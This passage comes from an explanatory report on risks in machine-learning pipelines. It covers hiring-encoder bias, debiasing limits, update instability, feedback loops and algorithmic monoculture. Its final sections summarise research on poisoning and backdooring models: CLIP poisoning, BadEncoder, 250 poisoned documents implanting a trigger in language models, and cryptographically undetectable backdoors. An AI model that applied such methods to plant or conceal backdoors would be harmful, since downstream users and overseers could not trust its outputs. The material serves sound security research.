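In *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025), Seshadri, Chen and colleagues repeated the ranking experiment with four commercial encoders and 154 job postings. All four encoders selected groups unequally for some jobs, but they didn't all favour the same group. Among the top 10% of résumés, White women were the largest group in 48% of cases with Cohere's encoder, and White men in 73% of cases with Mistral's. Combining the postings for each occupation raised the share of significant results from 3.7% to 30.7%, which Seshadri and colleagues attribute mostly to the larger samples. This is another reason not to treat the share of significant tests as a measure of the amount of bias.

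They also changed the name on a résumé that had made the top five and checked whether it stayed there. It dropped out nearly half the time when the new name suggested another gender or race, and about as often when the new name came from the same group. With Mistral's encoder, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of résumés from the top five. Much of what looks like discrimination in such a test may therefore be general instability. But gender still made a difference with the same encoder, where changing a male name to a female one removed 63% of résumés and the opposite change removed 28%.

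An audit can make this instability look harmless. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) added signals of gender, age, residence, language or disability to synthetic résumés in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, a project at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In their worked example, which had five jobs with 100 candidates each, the encoder passed 86 of 90 checks and failed none. One check measures the share of candidates who move into or out of the top ten, which was at most 3.2%, within the limit of 5%. But 3.2% of 500 is 16 candidates, eight of whom moved in and eight out, so 16% of the 50 shortlisted candidates lost their place. The percentage is small only because most candidates were never near the top-ten boundary. They also didn't compare these changes with the effect of harmless edits, such as a different name from the same group, so the audit can't separate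 bias from instability.

Chat models that answer yes or no to an application show a different trend. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 of them pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured White names by 2.1 percentage points. Later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for Black names of up to 3.0 points. They suggest that the companies' later training on desirable behaviour caused the change. An encoder that only supplies vectors may never have had such training, so these results are weak evidence about embedding-based screening.

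### Is it enough to clean the module?

One of the first remedies, which Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed in 2016, removes a gender direction from word vectors. If g is a vector of length 1 that points from male to female words, each neutral word w becomes

w′ = w − (w · g) g.

"Nurse" then has no component along g. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the repaired vectors still grouped words by gender. They took the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women before the repair, and ran k-means with k = 2 on the repaired vectors. The two clusters matched the original gender association for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the repair. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", from which it also differs in many ways other than along g. A later clustering step could therefore recreate the division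 that the repair was supposed to remove.

Removing gender clues from the text before encoding it has a similar limit. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested nine encoders on synthetic applications. With the original biographies, a classifier could predict gender with at least 97% accuracy. Removing names, pronouns and titles lowered its accuracy only to 75–80%.

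They then trained networks to score candidates, deliberately using scores biased by gender, since employers rarely have unbiased ones. Some of the networks also had a second output that predicted gender. Training adjusted the shared layers to reduce

(error in the score) − λ × (error in predicting gender),

which pushes them to discard information about gender. The dataset includes unbiased scores too, so Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys could check how many of the 100 truly best candidates appeared in each network's top 100. The table gives averages over the nine encoders, calculated from their results.

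| Text and training | Best men found | Best women found |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 93% | 40% |
| Original text, gender output | 91% | 61% |
| Cleaned text | 82% | 66% |
| Cleaned text, gender output | 88% | 69% |

Cleaning the text narrowed the gap between men and women more than the gender output did. Using both found more good candidates of each gender than cleaning alone, but left a slightly wider gap. So incomplete cleaning is still worth doing, at least on synthetic data with deliberately added bias.

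In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found that reducing bias in a pretrained language model did little to make the classifiers fine-tuned from it fairer. They tested one classifier that recognised occupations from biographies and another that detected toxic comments. Biases in the fine-tuning data explained the remaining disparities better than bias in the pretrained model did.

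This seems to contradict the hiring studies, in which the encoder determined the bias, but the pipelines differ. Wilson and Caliskan ranked résumés directly by distance, with no later training on hiring data. Tech Policy Lab's *TPL research on AI hiring bias sparks critical conversation* (2025) quotes the same explanation, that the models had no fine-tuning on domain-specific data. Nothing in such a pipeline can correct the distances, so the encoder's bias passes directly into the ranking. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder itself on labelled examples, and the patterns in those examples outweighed its original bias. If this explanation is right, the main risk is the encoder when an employer uses raw similarity and the labels when it fine-tunes. Running the same encoders through both kinds of pipeline on the same applicants would test this directly.

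### Labels can be biased too

Replacing an unsupervised module with a supervised one doesn't guarantee fairer decisions. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The algorithm predicted the cost of care as a proxy for need, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

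The model predicted costs accurately for both groups, so by ordinary measures it worked. An unsupervised model that grouped patients by symptoms might have treated them more fairly, if the records captured symptoms equally well for both groups. But the label made the mistake easier to find and fix than it would be in an unsupervised module, which has no stated target to question. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare the risk score with counts of chronic illness, and a new target that combined health with cost reduced the bias by 84%. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, recommend this kind of search for the source of a disparity, because quick repairs at one point of a pipeline often have little practical effect.

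### Why outlier detectors flag small groups

An anomaly detector can over-flag a group just because the group is small, even if the training data contains no stereotypes. Suppose the invented insurer describes each claim by one number. It has 9,900 claims from long-standing residents, spread evenly over an interval of length 10, and 100 from recent immigrants, spread evenly over a separate interval of the same length. The two groups are equally varied, but neighbouring claims are about 0.001 apart in the large group and 0.1 apart in the small one.

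A detector that scores each claim by the distance to its nearest neighbour will give every immigrant's claim a score about 100 times as high as anyone else's. If the insurer investigates the top 1%, it investigates all 100 immigrants and nobody else. If 1% of claims in each group are fraudulent, it catches one fraudulent claim and investigates 99 honest people.

Real data is less tidy, and adding features weakens the effect on distances. With ten features instead of one, the same difference in group size makes typical distances in the small group only about 1.6 times as large. That can still be enough, because the threshold depends on who ranks highest, regardless of the margin.

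### What fair clustering and fair outlier detection cost

Clusters can divide people by group as well, and any treatment that a company then assigns by cluster becomes a treatment by group. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, proposed a constraint to prevent this. If a cluster contains r members of one group and b of another, its balance is

min(r/b, b/r),

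which is 1 for an equal mix and 0 for a cluster with only one group. The algorithm first combines nearby people into the smallest sets that have the required mix, called fairlets, and then clusters the fairlets. When every cluster has the same mix as the population, no treatment assigned by cluster can reach one group more often than the other.

Balanced clusters describe their members less well. Suppose two customers from one group have yearly claims of $0 and $1,000, and two from another have claims of $9,000 and $10,000. With claims measured in thousands of dollars, ordinary k-means with k = 2 separates the groups, with a total squared distance of 1. The best perfectly balanced clusters pair $0 with $9,000 and $1,000 with $10,000, and their total is 81. If each customer pays their cluster's average cost, the customer with no claims pays $4,500. The algorithm can't be used to decide whether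 that is unfair or a reasonable way to share risk, because that is a question about insurance.

*Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (Ghadiri, Samadi and Vempala, 2021) defines fairness differently. Its method minimises the average squared distance to the cluster centres for whichever group has the largest average. Both groups in this example average 0.25, so the ordinary clusters already do well by that standard, even though their balance is 0. An insurer therefore has to choose between equal treatment rates and equally accurate segments before it picks a method.

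Fair outlier detection involves a similar choice. *FairOD* (Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu, 2021) trains a detector to flag each group at the same rate. It penalises any correlation between the anomaly score and group membership, and it also penalises changes to the order of scores within a group. Without the second penalty, the detector could equalise the rates by flagging people in the large group more or less at random.

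If the hypothetical insurer investigated 1% of each group, it would investigate 99 residents and one immigrant. This is a clear improvement if fraud is equally common in both groups. But if 5% of the immigrants' claims were fraudulent, the insurer could catch at most one of the five fraudulent claims. If none were, it would still have to investigate one honest person. To tell which situation it is in, the insurer needs confirmed cases of fraud from both groups, and it has few.

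These methods also require data on who belongs to which group, at least during training. Many companies don't record this, although auditors of the Dutch student-finance agency have used clustering to look for disparities without it. Using such data may also create legal risk. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the US lender Upstart, whose model approved Black and White applicants at different rates. The investigators ruled out fairness methods that use race to change a model, apparently for legal reasons, and tried different subsets of input features instead. They found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had replaced the one they were investigating.

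## How errors and updates spread through a pipeline

Companies often update their models. Upstart, for example, changed its model while investigators were still examining the old version. Each update to a module changes the input to everything downstream. A module can pass its own tests and still make the final decisions worse, so testing it in isolation is not enough.

### Changing anything changes everything

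A trained model mixes its inputs, so the best weight for one input depends on all the others. If the distribution of one input changes, the best weights for the rest can change too. Changes to the training settings or the choice of data can have the same effect. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to describe this problem, which they called entanglement and summarised as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

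Software engineers usually keep errors and updates from spreading between parts by specifying in advance what each part must do. They can then replace one part without examining the others. But companies use machine learning mostly where they can't write down the behaviour they want, and an unsupervised encoder doesn't even have labels to define that behaviour.

Even correcting an error can cause harm. Suppose the hypothetical insurer's encoder exaggerates the severity of back injuries, and the cost model trained on its output has learned to compensate. If the encoder team removes the exaggeration but nobody retrains the cost model, the cost model will keep compensating and set reserves for back injuries too low.

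The encoder team can warn downstream users only if it knows who they are. Sculley and colleagues point out that models often write their output to logs or files, where other teams find it and build on it without telling anyone. They call these teams undeclared consumers. At the insurer, the marketing department might start using the anomaly score from the claims database to decide who gets a renewal discount. The next time the fraud team retrains the encoder, some customers lose their discounts, and nobody in marketing can explain why. If those customers leave, the detector receives a different mix of claims the following year.

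Access restrictions make such users visible. A team can also keep a frozen copy of the old module until each user has tested the new one, but the copy becomes outdated and somebody has to maintain both.

### From a small change to a different decision

Suppose an update moves the representation of every input by at most ε. A downstream function g is L-Lipschitz if, for any two representations z and z′,

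|g(z′) − g(z)| ≤ L ‖z′ − z‖.

If an update moves the representation by at most ε, it can change the output of g, the model that uses the representation, by at most Lε, where L is the Lipschitz constant of g. For a linear model, L is the length of its weight vector. If L is 50, moving the representation by 0.01 can change the output by up to 0.5.

For the insurer's anomaly score, L is 1. A claim that moves by ε can't get more than ε closer to or further from any other claim, so its average distance to its nearest neighbours changes by at most ε. If the insurer also runs last year's claims through the new encoder, both claims in each pair can move by up to ε, so the limit is 2ε.

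The bound limits how far a score can move, but the decision can still change for any claim that scores within Lε of the threshold. Suppose the insurer's threshold is 5.0 and an update moves each score by at most 0.1. If 250 of the 3,000 flagged claims score below 5.1, and 350 of the claims paid automatically score above 4.9, the update could change the decision on all 600. Those 600 are only 0.6% of the month's 100,000 claims, but the 250 flagged claims are 8% of the files that investigators would have opened.

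The bound is useful only if the representations change little. Two encoders trained separately may represent the same information along different axes, as with the rotated coordinates for severity and age. In that case ε is large and the bound guarantees almost nothing, although a downstream model retrained on the new coordinates might work as well as before.

### Retraining on almost the same data

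Retraining the downstream model doesn't ensure that individual decisions stay the same. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) trained word embeddings on two versions of a text collection, trained the same kind of model on each embedding, and counted how often the two models disagreed. In one sentiment task, classifying sentences as positive or negative, adding 1% more text changed 15% of the predictions.

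Accuracy figures can hide such changes completely. If two models are each right 90% of the time and disagree on 15% of cases, the new model corrects the old one on 7.5% of cases and makes a new mistake on another 7.5%. Accuracy stays at 90%, but people in the second group get a wrong decision where the old model would have given them a right one.

Leszczynski and colleagues' main experiments compared embeddings trained on copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart. Disagreement ranged from 3.6% to 25.9%, depending on the task and the size of the embedding. Doubling the memory per word, by using more coordinates or more bits for each, reduced disagreement by 1.3 percentage points on average, but the benefit levelled off at about 1,000 bits per word. Larger representations also reduced disagreement with small versions of BERT, though less consistently. These models are tiny by current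 standards, so the percentages may not apply to a modern encoder.

They also derived a way to predict disagreement without training any downstream models. Let X be the matrix with one embedding per row, and y a list of labels for those rows. A linear regression on X predicts Py, where P projects y onto the space spanned by the columns of X. A regression on the retrained embeddings X̃ predicts P̃y. The expected disagreement, relative to the size of the labels, is

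E‖(P − P̃)y‖² / E‖y‖².

Disagreement is zero whenever the original embedding X and the retrained embedding X̃ span the same space, as they do after a rotation. It arises when the retrained embedding loses some directions and gains others. The analyst still has to assume which labels are likely, because a lost direction matters only if some label depends on it.

A simpler measure, the share of each word's five nearest neighbours that stays the same, worked at least as well in most comparisons. Its rank correlation with actual disagreement was 0.74 to 0.92, against 0.68 to 0.84 for the formula. The neighbour measure would also suit the insurer better, because the insurer's detector works on nearest neighbours.

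### Better modules, worse systems

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied what they call self-defeating improvements. These are updates that improve a module on its own test but make at least one downstream model worse, even after that model has been retrained.

Wu and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars. One module compares the images from two cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two images. A fixed formula converts disparity to depth, and two detectors use the depth to find cars and pedestrians. Wu and colleagues replaced a disparity module trained to minimise errors in depth with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained the detectors, using two different designs.

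| Detector (average precision, higher is better) | Old disparity module | New disparity module |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN, trained on nearby people only | 30.5 | 34.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet, trained on nearby people only | 44.1 | 46.1 |

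Depth equals a camera constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. With a constant of 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and one 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. If the module underestimates each disparity by 1, the near object appears 0.3 metres too far away and the distant one 7 metres too far. The new module was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, where most of the cars were. The losses for cars are only about one point, so chance may explain part of them, but lower accuracy at those distances would be expected to cause some loss.

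The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, so the new module should have helped, but the detectors also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues removed the distant pedestrians from the training data, the new module improved both detectors.

To locate such problems, they split the error of a downstream model w that uses a module v:

R(w, v) − R* = [R(w₁, v) − R*] + [R(w₂, v) − R(w₁, v)] + [R(w, v) − R(w₂, v)].

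Here R* is the lowest error any system could reach, w₁ is the best model that uses v's output, and w₂ is the best model of the type the team has chosen. The first bracket grows if v loses information that the decision needs, as probably happened with the cars. The second grows if the team's type of model is too simple to use the new output. For instance, a linear classifier gets worse if the update turns a straight boundary between two classes into a curved one. The third grows if the model needs more training data to learn from the new output. The pedestrian losses probably came from the second or third bracket.

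An update can also harm a system with several modules by making them too similar. Suppose the insurer has a second module that processes the text of each claim and detects information that the encoder misses. If the insurer switches to a better encoder that makes the same mistakes as the text module, the downstream model can no longer use one module's output to correct the other's mistakes.

All the trained modules in this experiment learned from labels, and each had its own test of how well it performed its task. For an unsupervised encoder, "better" often means only a lower training loss. That is a weaker guide to quality, because architectures that reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet sometimes produced nearly useless representations.

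### Keeping new representations compatible with old ones

Many systems store representations and compare new inputs with them. The insurer's detector compares new claims with last year's, and a face-recognition service compares new pictures with a gallery of known people. When the service updates its encoder, it has to run every stored picture through the new one. This is called backfilling, and it can take a great deal of computation for a gallery of billions.

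Shen, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning*, tried to make backfilling unnecessary. The old encoder had trained together with a classifier that recognised people from its output. Shen and colleagues froze that classifier and trained the new encoder φ to minimise

(error of a new classifier on φ) + λ × (error of the old classifier on φ).

The second term pushes the new encoder to place each face where the old classifier can recognize it. The table shows how often a search identified the right person at a false positive rate of 1%. The new encoders trained on twice as much data as the old one.

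| Encoder for new pictures | Encoder for the gallery | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 59.3% |
| New, ordinary training | Old | 0.0% |
| New, compatible training | Old | 70.7% |
| New, compatible training | New, compatible training | 74.4% |
| New, ordinary training | New, ordinary training | 76.9% |

An ordinary new encoder is useless with the old gallery, but it is the most accurate option once the gallery has been backfilled. Compatible training improves accuracy by 11 points immediately, but leaves it 2.5 points below the ordinary encoder's if the service backfills later. It also failed in one case where the two encoders used different types of loss function, and in another where the new encoder could not produce negative numbers.

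Later papers are more critical of the accuracy lost to compatibility. *Darwinian Model Upgrades* (2022) reports a significant loss when both sides use the compatible encoder, and *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) attributes such losses to matching the old model's flawed output. The second paper also describes a compromise in which the service starts using a compatible encoder immediately and backfills the gallery in the background.

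The insurer couldn't use the method of Shen and colleagues directly, because it requires an old classifier and an encoder trained without labels has none. They also tested a version without a classifier that pulls each new representation towards the old one, but it identified only 0.5% of people. Any method that ties a new encoder to an old one may also preserve the old one's reliance on irrelevant features. The insurer has only 1.2 million claims from last year, so it should probably re-encode them all and set a new threshold.

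### Labels only for the cases a detector picks

A detector also affects the data that later models learn from, because it selects which claims are investigated and only investigated claims get a reliable label.

In the invented insurer's first month, the detector caught 800 of 1,000 fraudulent claims. Suppose 200 of the fraudulent claims were exaggerated claims for water damage, which look ordinary, and the detector flagged only 40 of them. The insurer received 1,000 water-damage claims in all, so 20% were fraudulent. It then trains a supervised fraud model on data that labels every claim paid without investigation as honest. In that data, only 4% of water-damage claims are fraudulent. The new model ranks water-damage claims as low risk, so investigators open fewer of them and the recorded fraud rate falls further.

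Training only on investigated claims would remove the false "honest" labels. But investigators opened only the unusual water-damage claims, which are not representative of the rest.

Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop and suggest adding some randomness or shielding part of the data from the model's influence. Random checks alone are an inefficient way to find rare fraud. Only one in 485 of the 97,000 claims paid automatically is fraudulent, so opening 300 of them at random would uncover 0.6 cases on average. An unsupervised module can make the search more efficient. If the insurer clusters the claims into 20 groups, one of which consists of the water-damage claims, and opens 15 random files from each, it should find about three fraudulent claims in the water-damage group, with a 96% chance of finding at least one. This depends on the clusters separating the neglected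 type of fraud from everything else, which nobody can check in advance.

Training without labels avoids part of the problem. For example, the IRS models that train on current returns can learn from taxpayers who have never been examined. But an anomaly detector has its own feedback loop, because the fraud it misses, like the 200 whiplash claims, becomes part of the data it compares new cases with.

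### When many organisations share a module

If several companies build on one encoder, its mistakes recur in each company's decisions. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject a given good applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 20%. The average number of wrong rejections doesn't change, but the same applicants are rejected by all five employers.

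Sharing an algorithm can also make decisions worse overall. Suppose two companies hire from a pool with one outstanding candidate. Each company's staff rank the candidate first 60% of the time and last otherwise, while an algorithm ranks the candidate first 65% of the time and last otherwise. If both companies rely on their own staff, and the staff err independently, the probability that one of them hires the candidate is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. If both use the algorithm, the probability is only 65%, because the company that chooses second works from the same list. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses this kind of loss in a model of hiring and compares it to a crop monoculture, in which one disease can destroy every plant.

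Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether systems that share components, such as training data, are more likely to fail the same people. Using different models may not help much, because they also make similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but so did accurate models with neither in common. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

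Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rank real résumés, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top-ranked quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants were no doubt unsuitable.

Shared models look better once employers have to compete for staff. In a simulation where each employer hired one person, applicants who found work got the jobs they liked best when every employer used the same model, because favoured applicants had many offers to choose from. Applying widely also mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely if employers ranked applicants at random. Among the markets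 that used language models, employers did worst with a single shared model and best with the latest models, which were similar to one another but accurate enough to make up for it.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the welfare lost in one model of a hiring market, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. But total welfare can stay high while some applicants are seriously harmed because they are rejected everywhere, so how worrying monoculture is depends partly on how much that harm matters.

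The newest measurements compare base language models, which have mostly just learned to predict text through self-supervised training, with the same models after further training. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked both versions of ten models from ten companies to choose between pairs of invented applicants. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. If each model had an independent 50% chance of choosing an applicant less than half the time, about 1% of applicants would be excluded. The base models excluded 5.6% and the further-trained models 17.3%.

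Most of the agreement appeared after the self-supervised stage, which is evidence against blaming that stage alone. Bone and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the models recognising qualified applicants better. But the further training also made the models less favourable to older people, and exclusion reached 20.1% for applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% for younger ones. A base model's choices may also be too erratic to show how similar its representation is to those of other models. Since none of the ten companies shared a model, the study doesn't measure the more extreme case of many organisations using one frozen encoder.

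### Tracing a fault across components

When a decision goes wrong, the cause may lie several components upstream or in another company. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) propose recording how data flows through the whole pipeline, including where each piece of data came from, how each component processed it, where the output went, and which organisation was responsible at each step.

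Suppose the insurer kept such records for every claim, including the versions of the claim form, encoder and threshold, and the date of the stored claims used for comparison. After a wave of complaints about needless investigations, an engineer looks up the claims involved and finds that they all went through version 7 of the encoder, but the detector compared them with claims encoded by version 6. The engineer can then follow the records forwards to find every other claim with the same mismatch, as well as the marketing department's discounts. Without the records, the engineer would see only a list of high scores, because the numbers in a representation don't show which encoder produced them. Sculley and colleagues similarly recommend that a prediction carry information about the model behind it and how to use it.

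Singh and colleagues also expect legal benefits, since the records could show which company caused a harm or broke a contract. They argue for the idea but don't measure how much faster it helps anyone find a fault. The method also depends on cooperation. An insurer that rents its encoder from a supplier may never learn that the supplier has changed it, and a department that copies scores into a spreadsheet leaves no record of what it does with them.

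Even complete records show only the path of the data, such as which encoder processed a scan. Somebody has to examine the encoder itself to discover that it responded to a printed label instead of the lungs.

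## Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

PubMedCLIP came to rely on printed marks in X-rays by accident, but an attacker who can tamper with an encoder's training data could create the same kind of fault deliberately. This tampering, called poisoning, can install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch on an image or a certain phrase in a text.

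Training without labels makes poisoning easier, because nobody has to look at each example. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) points out that large sets of captioned images go from the internet to the training algorithm without human review. Automatic cleaning removes duplicates and obvious noise, but it isn't a security measure. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. A company that trains only on its own records is still exposed, because outsiders help to write them. For example, anyone who files a claim with the invented insurer adds to the data for next year's detector.

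### How far an attacker can move a detector

Ordinary behaviour changes over time, so many anomaly detectors keep learning while they run. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much an attacker can exploit this in a simple detector that looks for attacks in internet traffic. It stores the centre c of n past inputs and flags a new input x if ‖x − c‖ > r. If it accepts x, it updates the centre. A detector that remembers everything uses

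c′ = c + (x − c)/n,

where n grows by one with each input. A detector with a fixed window keeps n constant and drops an old input x_old for each new one:

c′ = c + (x − x_old)/n.

The simplest fixed-window version removes the current centre instead of an old input, so it uses the first formula with a constant n.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and all its data, and can add inputs but not change or delete existing ones. The attacker wants to move the centre towards a harmful input until the detector accepts it. The simplest detector rejects anything further than r from the centre, which limits how far one input can move the centre. If D is the distance the centre has moved towards the harmful input, in units of r, one input can raise D by at most 1/n.

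| Assumption | Limit on D after i attack inputs | Example with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The detector remembers everything | ln(1 + i/n) | Moving the centre 3 radii takes at least 19,086 inputs |
| Fixed window, attacker supplies all new data | i/n | Moving it 3 radii takes 3,000 inputs |
| Fixed window, attacker supplies a share ν of new data | ν/(1 − ν) on average | With a 10% share, the centre moves at most 0.11 radii |

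With a growing memory, each step is smaller than the last, and the first i steps, 1/(n + 1), 1/(n + 2) and so on, add up to at most ln(1 + i/n). This makes the detector hard to manipulate, but it also makes it equally slow to adapt to legitimate changes in the data, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

The limit in the last row doesn't depend on i, so patience doesn't help the attacker. The average change in D per input is

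[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n.

Each attack input shifts the centre by the same amount. Legitimate inputs pull it back, more strongly the further it has moved. The two effects balance when the centre's displacement D equals ν/(1 − ν), where ν is the fraction of inputs that are attacks.

This calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest inputs. But once the centre has moved, some of them fall outside the radius and no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false positive rate exceeds a limit α, the detector stops learning and returns to a safe earlier state. The limit on D then becomes

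[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)],

which for a 10% share and an α of 0.5% is 0.117 instead of 0.111.

Tests of the theory used 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack. With full control of the new data, the number of inputs an attacker had to replace was at most 35% of the number the detector started with. With limited control, the attacker had to generate between 5.5% and 15.2% of all traffic, depending on the type of attack. In one simulation, the formula predicted that the attack would need 15.2% of traffic, and the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Generating that much traffic would be expensive on a busy website but not on a quiet one.

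The insurer can't rely on these limits because they depend on averaging. The 200 near-identical whiplash claims were only 0.017% of the year's 1.2 million claims and would barely move an average, but they were enough to distort the results of the insurer's nearest-neighbour detector.

Some clustering methods are just as sensitive. If single linkage joins only claims that are at most $1,500 apart, claims for $1,000, $2,000, $7,000 and $9,000 form three groups. Adding claims for $3,000, $4,000, $5,000 and $6,000 would link the $1,000, $2,000 and $7,000 claims into one group.

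### Backdoors that pass to downstream classifiers

Someone who poisons an encoder has less control than someone who poisons a supervised classifier, because the encoder doesn't output a class. The attacker can only influence how the encoder represents an input and hope that a later classifier misclassifies it.

Carlini and Terzis showed in 2021 that an attacker can control some of a model's outputs by poisoning a very small share of its training data. They trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned images. With only three poisoned examples, a model assigned a particular image to the class the attacker wanted, out of 1,000 classes, 40% of the time. With 300 poisoned examples, or 0.01% of the data, adding a small patch to other images made the model assign them to the attacker's class about half the time. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall significantly.

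The patch worked because it dominated the encoder's representation of an image. Pairs of images with the patch had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.1 for ordinary pairs. However, the backdoor sometimes affected classification by caption without affecting a linear classifier trained on the same encoder.

According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), attacks on supervised models generally require poisoning 1–10% of the data, and detection methods designed for those attacks can fail on CLIP.

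An attacker can also alter a finished encoder and republish it. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) did this in *BadEncoder* without changing the data or training of any downstream classifier. In one test, a road-sign classifier built on the altered encoder labelled 98.6% of images containing the trigger as priority signs, compared with 2.8% for one built on a clean encoder. Its accuracy on normal signs was 82.3%, against 81.8% with the clean encoder, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack. Across six combinations of training data and task, the attack's success rate ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%. Three defences, including two designed to detect backdoored classifiers, were not sufficient to counter it.

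These early experiments mostly used small images, and their triggers were easy to see. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), which proposes a newer defence for encoders, lists later attacks, some with invisible triggers and others designed to leave the data distribution unchanged. If the insurer downloaded an encoder with such a backdoor, its anomaly detector and cost model could both inherit the backdoor.

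### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether a small number of poisoned documents can harm a large language model despite the volume of text it learns from. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones.

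In one experiment, poisoned training documents gave language models a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the training data.

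For Kloft and Laskov's detector, by contrast, the share of poisoned data was decisive. This is probably because honest traffic pulls the centre back, whereas ordinary documents don't contain the trigger phrase and so do little to counteract what the model has learned about it. They may still have some effect, since in a separate test, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German gradually weakened during further training on clean text.

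Gibberish is easy to measure and fairly harmless. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a more complex behaviour, such as approving certain insurance claims. It also doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, or whether the number of documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour by fine-tuning finished models to obey dangerous requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

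### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. For any application, the company can use the key to find a tiny change, such as altering a few digits of the requested amount, that makes the model approve it. The backdoor is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one.

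If the bank can only submit inputs and observe outputs, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. To find an input that reveals the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature.

The stronger theorem holds even if the bank inspects the weights and the training data. It covers random Fourier features, a method that passes each input through randomly chosen wave functions and then trains a simple classifier on the results. The company follows this method, but its random numbers contain a pattern along one secret direction. Finding that pattern is as hard as a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is hard if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are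 hard. A similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer assumes that sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern in only a few of many coordinates, is hard. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

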